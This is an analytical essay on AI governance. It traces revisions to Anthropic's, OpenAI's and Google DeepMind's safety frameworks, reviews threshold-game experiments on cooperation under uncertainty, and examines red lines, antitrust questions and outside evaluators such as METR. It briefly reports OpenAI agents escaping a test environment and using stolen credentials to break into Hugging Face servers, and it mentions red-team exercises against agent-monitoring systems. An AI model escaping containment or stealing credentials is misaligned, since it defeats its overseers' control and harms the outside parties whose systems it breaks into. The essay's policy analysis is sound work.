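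This version took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the changes to the policy and assesses the company's models as of 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated from the unredacted figures that the factor was 1.97, which no available measurement can distinguish from 2. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold.

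Anthropic soon announced that it had met the threshold even under the stricter definition. Zinner reports that it did so on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what current models had done. The announcement is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic had changed the definition to avoid meeting the threshold. It could have waited for proof, and its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold by itself.

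The required response changed more. The 2025 policy required security against state-level thieves at the equivalent threshold. Anthropic dropped that requirement in February, less than nine months before it would have applied. Under the current policy, Anthropic recommends that standard to the industry and commits itself to ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and a published account of the results.

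### Applying the test

| Date | Change | Reason given | How close was the limit to binding? | Burden on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Testing interval doubled | Hurried tests were worse | Already missed | Lower |
| Oct 2024 | Self-replication threshold demoted | The ability at that level did not need ASL-3 | Unclear | Lower |
| Oct 2024 | AI research threshold added | Progress might outpace testing | Not close | Higher |
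| Mar 2025 | State weapons threshold added | To clarify what needs more than ASL-3 | Not close | Higher |
| Mar 2025 | Promise to define the next tests withdrawn | Abilities do not come in neat levels | Two months away | Lower |
| May 2025 | More insiders excluded | Few could steal a model | Eight days away | Lower |
| Feb 2026 | Pause commitment removed | Collective action | Not yet triggered | Lower |
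| Feb 2026 | State-level security made a recommendation | One company cannot do it alone | Under nine months away | Lower |
| Feb 2026 | Entry-level researcher threshold removed | Not discussed in the announcement | Already hard to rule out | Lower |
| Feb 2026 | Risk Reports and Roadmap added | Transparency | Applied at once | Higher |
| Apr 2026 | Oversight trust may request outside reviews | None in the change log | Applied at once | Higher |
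| May 2026 | Threshold for new weapons reworded | To fit the threat better | Unclear | Mixed |
| July 2026 | AI research threshold narrowed | To capture runaway acceleration | Perhaps a week away | Lower |

The May 2026 change is mixed because it lowered the amount of harm required to meet the threshold but raised the capability required. The February threshold covered models that "significantly help" a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording covers damage comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model must be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist.

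Eight of the 13 changes made the policy less demanding and four made it more so. This count depends on how the revisions are divided, and the changes vary greatly in importance. The pattern could also be innocent, since a company that writes rules before it understands a danger may well make some too strict. However, Anthropic did not justify any of the eight with a new measurement showing that a danger was smaller than it had thought. Its reasons mostly concerned the quality of tests, the behaviour of competitors, the political climate and what one company could achieve.

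Removing the pause commitment was an openly stated change of values rather than drift, much like the American nuclear regulator's proposal to tolerate higher doses. Anthropic used to judge its models by whether their own risk was acceptable, and it now asks whether the world is safer if it keeps up with its rivals. Anyone who rejects that change knows what to argue against. Removing the entry-level researcher threshold comes closer to drift. So does dropping radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's list of risks, which Williams and Freund found the new text did not explain.

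Readers can do this kind of checking because Anthropic keeps every old version online and has posted marked-up comparisons for most of the small revisions. In May 2026 its list still had no comparison for the February rewrite, although readers needed one most for that revision.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked four dangers, including a model's ability to persuade people to change their beliefs. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. It did not cite evidence that persuasive models were less dangerous than it had thought. The limit had not yet blocked a release, but in 2024 OpenAI had rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion, one step below the level that would have done so.

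The 2025 framework also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under conditions that Anthropic's clause had lacked, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

Part of the dropped category has since returned in a separate document. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with Californian and European rules. The new framework covers "harmful manipulation", one of the risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to assess. OpenAI said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach, but in August, according to Axios, it announced that it would rewrite its safety rules. By November it had introduced safety cases, structured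 arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

Google DeepMind made its promises conditional a year before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did. That September it tightened the framework by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework, and by extending safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could accelerate AI research.

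All three companies now rely more on arguments about particular models and less on safeguards fixed in advance. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but it makes a gradual weakening of standards harder to detect. Anyone can spot a revised threshold by comparing two versions of a policy, but if a company starts accepting weaker arguments as "strong", the text stays the same.

### Pauses outside the written thresholds

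OpenAI halted some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, at about the time it promised to rewrite its rules. In a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

That trigger was a failure of containment. The capability thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework concern what a model could do in biology, computer security and AI research, so a model does not cross one merely by getting online. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the controls OpenAI now has in place. Its most advanced training runs have no live internet connection, its strongest models continually test the barriers, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures directly address the containment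 failure, but they do not specify when OpenAI must pause again.

Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February, then delayed its next model in November. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining by at least six weeks to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to help improve later ones.

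Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay. It came less than three weeks after Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI research, but the company's policy did not clearly require a delay. Under the July text, Anthropic must delay after meeting this threshold only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with comparable models have strong safeguards that it has not matched. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's measures as voluntary and calls pausing AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable".

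These episodes weaken the claim that competitive pressure prevents a company from stopping. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's share price even rose on the news, although one day's trading is little evidence of what a longer halt would cost. The six-week pause is also far shorter than the one the old policy could have required, which would have lasted until the safeguards were ready. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, so the company itself will decide how long the delay lasts.

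## How uncertainty about the danger point affects agreement

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment because it did not want to stop while its competitors continued. A shared limit would solve that problem if every developer kept to it. Whether they would keep to it depends partly on how precisely they know where the danger begins. Economists have studied this effect in experiments with students, using poker chips and small sums of money.

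### The threshold game

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put players in groups of ten and gave each one €11 to spend on chips for a common fund. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the fund paid each of the ten players €0.05. But if the fund ended below a threshold, every player lost €15.

Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips, and nine players have bought 15 each. The tenth can complete the total or buy nothing:

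Cost of buying 15 chips: 10 × €0.10 + 5 × €1 = €6

Loss from buying none: €15 + 15 × €0.05 = €15.75

Each player clearly does better by contributing if the other nine do. If nobody else contributes, a player should keep the money, because one person can't reach the threshold of 150 alone. Economists call this a coordination game. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a treaty can succeed under these conditions because fear of the catastrophe is enough to enforce it.

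Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. The group is safe only if all ten players buy 20 chips. The last chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which gives its buyer this return:

1% × €15 + €0.05 = €0.20

The chip costs €1 and is worth €0.20 to each of the ten players, or €2 in all. A selfish player won't buy it, because the buyer gets back only €0.20, even though the group as a whole would gain. The game has become a prisoners' dilemma, in which individual self-interest leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would.

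The same calculation shows how much uncertainty the players can bear. An expensive chip repays its buyer if:

€15 ÷ width of the range + €0.05 ≥ €1

This holds for ranges up to about 15.8 chips wide. Beyond that, holding back pays.

### What the players did

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with five versions of the game, each played by ten groups of students at the University of Magdeburg. Before buying chips, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding.

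| Possible thresholds | Return to the buyer of a €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version gave themselves at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. Cooperation fell sharply between the second and third rows, close to where the theory predicted. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results exactly, which suggests both papers report the same groups. If so, the second paper extends the first but does not replicate it.

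The 2012 experiment also made the size of the loss uncertain, between €10 and €20, while keeping the threshold at 150. All ten groups succeeded. Players could therefore cooperate without knowing how large the loss would be, but only if they knew the threshold.

Uncertainty about the threshold made players pledge more but contribute less. When players knew the threshold, the average proposal was 152 chips, pledges added up to 147, and groups contributed 151. When they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, the average proposal rose to 166 and pledges to 158, but groups contributed only 77. In a questionnaire, players said they had used proposals to encourage others to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg saw a parallel with the Copenhagen accord, in which governments endorsed a 2°C limit and then pledged cuts too small to meet it.

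### Later tests and the limits of the laboratory

Real negotiators meet repeatedly and can see whether others have kept their word. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment with both features. Groups of six played ten rounds, and everyone could see what the others contributed. Each player started with $40 and lost 90% of whatever remained if the group's contributions fell short of the threshold. Nine of ten groups reached a known threshold of $120. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only three of ten groups contributed $120, the average of the possible values.

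Halfway through, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. When the new range was $84 to $156, four of ten groups gave at least $120. When it was $108 to $132, seven of ten did, though with so few groups the improvement from three to seven could be due to chance. Only two of those last ten groups gave the $132 that would have made them safe.

These results support the main finding but suggest that uncertainty does less damage. Groups facing the widest range gave $101 on average, compared with $119 when the threshold was known, a smaller drop than in Magdeburg, where contributions halved. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a group facing that range would have maximised its expected earnings by giving about $107. The groups came close to that amount, so their low success rate is poor evidence of selfishness. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite research in which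 players cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

All these players were equally rich, faced equal losses and knew the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that earlier experiments had given players known probabilities, which negotiators seldom have. In later experiments that withheld the odds, some groups did worse, but others did about as well, according to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*. The dividing line of 15.8 chips depends entirely on the prices in one game. The experiments are good evidence that uncertainty about a danger point can undermine cooperation, but they can't be used to predict how much uncertainty an agreement among AI developers would withstand.

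### Why a conventional number can still help

Players who knew the threshold still had to settle how many chips each would buy. Five of them could have bought 20 and the other five 10, but more than half of all players bought exactly 15. Equal shares were a focal point, to use the economist Thomas Schelling's term, as 2°C was in the climate talks.

A focal point settles which number to choose, but it doesn't remove the temptation to break the agreement. In the game with thresholds from 100 to 200, the safe plan of 20 chips each was just as obvious, but only 2 of 100 players followed it.

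Players could remove the temptation by attaching a penalty to the number they had chosen. In that game, a player who held back the ten expensive chips while everyone else cooperated would save €10 but lose €0.50 in returns and add ten percentage points to the chance of losing €15:

€10 − €0.50 − €1.50 = €8

A fine of more than €8 would make cooperation the better choice again, even though the true threshold would remain just as uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A conventional limit can therefore sustain cooperation as a known danger point would, if the parties can detect and penalize violations.

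### From poker chips to AI developers

AI developers know less than the players did, since nobody can tell them what range the danger point lies in or how likely each value in that range is. There may be several such points, or risk may rise with ability without any such point. Pachocki expects powerful new abilities within a certain window of perplexity but cannot say what they will be. If developers behave like the players in Magdeburg, they will propose strict limits and then fail to keep to them.

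The analogy with AI is imperfect. The chip game adds up everyone's contributions, so a generous player can make up for one who gives little. With AI, one developer's model might harm everyone, and the others' restraint would not compensate. A developer that goes past a limit may also gain customers and a lead in research, whereas a player who contributed less only saved a few euros. On the other hand, there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with almost 200 governments in the climate talks, and a small group can monitor its members more closely.

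### Red lines from Beijing to the United Nations

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, signed a statement after a meeting in Beijing. It proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its power unduly
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
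- be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself
- be able to mislead its makers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other four lines

The Beijing statement gave scientists from rival countries a common list of red lines, but it was not binding and included no tests or penalties. Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed Anthropic's own threshold for known weapons, but whether it crossed the statement's line on weapons is open to argument because the scientists named no one to decide.

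Two months later, at the Seoul summit, governments joined the 16 developers in making promises about intolerable risk. Jackson and colleagues recount that 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate ministerial statement. The developers' promise led most of them to publish safety frameworks, but the twelve that SaferAI scored contained no probability of harm. The governments had hoped to develop proposals for thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit ended without any shared thresholds.

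More than 200 public figures and 70 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. The call asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. It suggested examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command, but left governments to decide what the red lines should be.

With less than four weeks to go, they have not reached such an agreement, though UN officials have kept asking for one. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, which would be almost a year after the campaign's deadline. Xinhua's *Guterres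 calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's own call to action urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. The next day Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The United States is the main obstacle. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, although The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) mentions progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping. The campaign's failure is weak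 evidence for the theory of the threshold game, because a government that objects to international control in principle might refuse it even if scientists knew exactly where the danger point was.

### The White House accord

Trump preferred an agreement with the companies. On 29 September 2026 he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which used his new official term for AI. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

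1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. But the accord sets no level of ability or risk that a model may not exceed, and it creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that it does not rule out later laws and that Amodei called it only "a start". Its main contribution to a shared limit is the outside auditor, because someone has to check that a limit is kept. However, the company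 being audited may still choose the auditor.

### Calls for a common pace

Amodei had asked for more than this two weeks earlier. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for slowing AI development and offered a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, and Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment about evaluators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but objected that Anthropic was winning the race and that the industry should not regulate itself. The leader does have an interest in a slower race, which is a reason to examine who would benefit from a particular limit, but that interest doesn't make the danger less real.

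On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as the common measure. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

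Leaving out the number makes a proposal easier to support, because no company yet has to give anything up, but it also removes a focal point for agreement. A specific figure, even a provisional one, would let each company work out what it would lose under the limit and say whether it would comply. There may not be much time to settle on one. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

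### The antitrust dispute

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. An agreement between AI companies to improve their models more slowly could look like a cartel's agreement to cut production. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

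On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement through their public support for a slowdown. Under American law, companies may independently follow a competitor's public example, so the subscribers must prove an agreement and not just similar behaviour. A focal point, such as a number that one company announces and the others adopt, could coordinate the companies without a meeting, but a plaintiff could cite that coordination as evidence of collusion.

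A good motive may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous, because that was a question for Congress. Courts are more tolerant of industry safety standards, so a shared method for testing models would probably carry less legal risk than a shared cap on their capabilities.

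Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. A limit set by the government would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement. Altman has said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. That is true of each company's own precautions, but less clearly true of a limit the companies agree on together.

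### Banning conduct or limiting a number

Prohibiting a kind of conduct has a major advantage over setting a numerical limit, because the parties don't need to know where the danger begins. Schelling observed that armies could settle on "no gas" more easily than "some gas", because any permitted amount raises the questions of how much, where and when. Zero is a natural focal point. Presidents Biden and Xi needed no measurement to affirm in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

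That agreement was easy partly because neither government wanted to hand over the decision. Even a simple ban is hard to win when the conduct is useful. Guterres asked in 2023 for a treaty by 2026 to prohibit lethal weapons that work without human control, but in November 2026 he was still asking governments to begin negotiations. A strict ban on AI that improves itself would face similar resistance, because developers are trying to automate their own research. The Beijing statement would allow self-improvement with human approval and help, so it is easier to accept but rules out much less.

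How easily a red line can be verified depends more on the particular rule than on whether it contains a number. Outsiders can sometimes see the results of forbidden conduct, such as a cyberattack, but only after the harm is done. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear command is almost impossible to check. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and ran a large secret weapons programme anyway. A limit on training computation is easier to check in advance if inspectors have access to the data centres. Three of the five Beijing lines forbid an ability rather than an act, so they too would need a numerical cut-off on a test.

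Once agreed, a complete ban is harder to erode gradually than a numerical limit, because the first violation is conspicuous. A company that has accepted a perplexity limit of 0.70 can more easily argue for 0.69. But a ban can fail when the banned conduct becomes more valuable. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines since 2025 because they feared a Russian attack. Altman and Brockman want their limits to loosen over time, so the companies would have to agree in advance on the evidence that justifies each step. Otherwise, they would have to renegotiate each limit just as the leading company was about to reach it.

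## Who sets and checks AI limits

Altman and Brockman want limits that loosen in steps, so someone must judge at each step whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. At present, the developer usually makes that judgment. New laws can punish a company for breaking its own published rules. Outsiders see more than they did two years ago, but few of them can stop a model.

### Inside the companies

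Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects board members and, since April 2026, can request outside reviews.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees makes recommendations, executives decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorney general of Delaware that this committee could halt a release. The committee has less control over the rules. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal department runs the update process and presents important updates to the committee "for oversight", which is weaker than approval.

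A committee also has to hear about a problem before it can act. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The Frontier Model Forum writes guidance that its members may ignore. It consists of the AI companies themselves, whereas ACGIH's committee began with government officials. The White House accord gives no outsider authority over the companies that signed it. President Trump has talked of a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), without saying who would sit on it.

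### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all use training computation to decide which models they cover. None of them sets a level of ability or risk that a model may not exceed.

| Law | Whose danger threshold? | Outside testing | Strongest sanction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company's own, which it must publish and follow | Optional, but the company must disclose how far it used outsiders | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
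| RAISE Act | The company's own, which it must publish and follow | Optional; a new state office will oversee developers | Fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | The company's own, which it must justify if it signs the Code | The Code requires it, with exceptions | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |

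The European Commission has the clearest power to overrule a developer. It can test a model itself, order the company to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, make it take the model off the European market. California's attorney general can only sue for fines, and a company can avoid those by changing its rules before it breaks them. The state's law, SB 53, requires the company to publish and justify an important change within 30 days. It would therefore have allowed Anthropic to drop its pause commitment as it did.

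The Code excuses a company from outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit" input from outside experts.

The laws have changed some of what companies write. California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. OpenAI's newer framework, written for regulators, uses similar figures, although its *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. The newer framework still gives no acceptable probability for a catastrophe.

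Legislators had passed stricter versions. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal from the final law. Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out large models whether or not people used them in risky settings. Hochul wanted rules that matched California's.

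### Outside evaluators

METR is the best-known outside evaluator of frontier models. Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. In 2023, METR published the idea behind AI companies' safety frameworks. It is funded by donations, refuses money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from frontier companies' employees, but it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses. Its website lists 25 technical staff, a quarter of the number of people Anthropic moved to safety work in November.

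Government institutes do some of the checking. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began testing unreleased models in 2024 under voluntary agreements that gave them no power to block a release. The British institute also helps fund METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice.

Outside evaluators' access to AI companies' systems has widened quickly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents and found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

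AI companies still set the terms of outside review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report for evidence, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the assessment of AI research that METR published in November, Anthropic gave METR access to far more of its data but then redacted most of the important evidence. METR could at least disclose the redactions.

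### Evidence for and against capture

The companies clearly control their limits. Carpenter and Moss's standard also requires that they have bent those limits away from the public interest, which is harder to establish. The vetoed California bill and the original New York text provide stricter versions for comparison, and technology companies lobbied against both. But many academics also opposed the California bill, and the governors' reasons were not obviously pretexts.

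Political donations raise the same suspicion but don't show whether it is correct. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political fund aligned with Trump, The Straits Times reports, and Brockman attended the White House meeting that produced the accord. Trump had promised before his election to repeal Biden's AI rules, so the gift may have rewarded his policy rather than changed it.

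In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The complaint about authority is the strongest, because even an evaluator without ties to the industry would need the company's permission for access.

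METR's published work doesn't look captured, though. In May, a review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, METR also bluntly criticized Anthropic's public claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative.

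In both cases, METR criticised an argument. It agreed that the risk from the models in the August report was low, so its finding gave Anthropic no reason to withdraw a product. An evaluator who concluded that a profitable model had to come off the market would strain the arrangement much more.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, which published a detailed report in late August.

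About a month later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material might have reached an outside safety organisation. On 9 October OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the violations a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

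The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job, but gave him no details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers say in their joint letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

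The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company that guards dangerous models needs rules about secrets and must sometimes enforce them. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the breach and has not described it, so other employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. That could make them cautious even if the dismissals were justified. OpenAI still allowed some outside scrutiny, since the test of its monitoring systems appeared on 22 October.

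SB 53 protects safety staff who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR among these recipients.

### Publishing the evidence

Workplace limits rested on letters and telephone calls that nobody could later examine. A public evidence file with the test results, methods and reasons for a decision would let outsiders find such weaknesses, as EFSA's file on BPA let German scientists do.

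Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks AI needs such files more than it needs auditors at this stage. She works at METR but writes in a personal capacity. She argues that an auditor checks a claim against an accepted standard, but researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. They can't develop one if the evidence stays private.

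A duty to publish works only if someone enforces it. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year. A 2020 study by Nicholas DeVito and two colleagues found that, of 4,209 trials due to report results, only 41% had met the deadline and 64% had reported at all. AI developers have a further excuse for withholding information, because some details would help attackers or competitors. A company can publish a long document and redact the part that matters, so it should state a reason for each redaction and let an outsider read the redacted text.

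### Access to unreleased models

Outside evaluators need to start work before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the break-in supports it.

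Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. The company has taken two main steps since then:

- On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consultancy Accenture as a partner. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture's staff will test models and safeguards, but no standards yet exist for what they may see or how they should report it.
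- On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. It has six members and Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is also evaluating models.

METR used this wider access to produce its November assessment. Anthropic made a real concession by giving up its veto, but the redactions show how much control it kept.

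Amodei compared the plan to banking, where government supervisors work inside large banks, with mixed results. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found its supervisors too deferential to the banks. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on trades that dozens of resident examiners had failed to stop. Those examiners also had legal powers, whereas Anthropic can tell METR to leave.

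Giving evaluators access also creates a security risk, since every evaluator who holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR reported two incidents in 2026: the theft of a key to public models and a systematic probe of its systems. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### Conflict-of-interest rules

Rules on who sets and checks AI limits should prevent conflicts of interest like that of the Dow toxicologist who drafted limits for Dow's products. Anthropic itself says an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, its evaluator, fits these criteria poorly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming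 tool.

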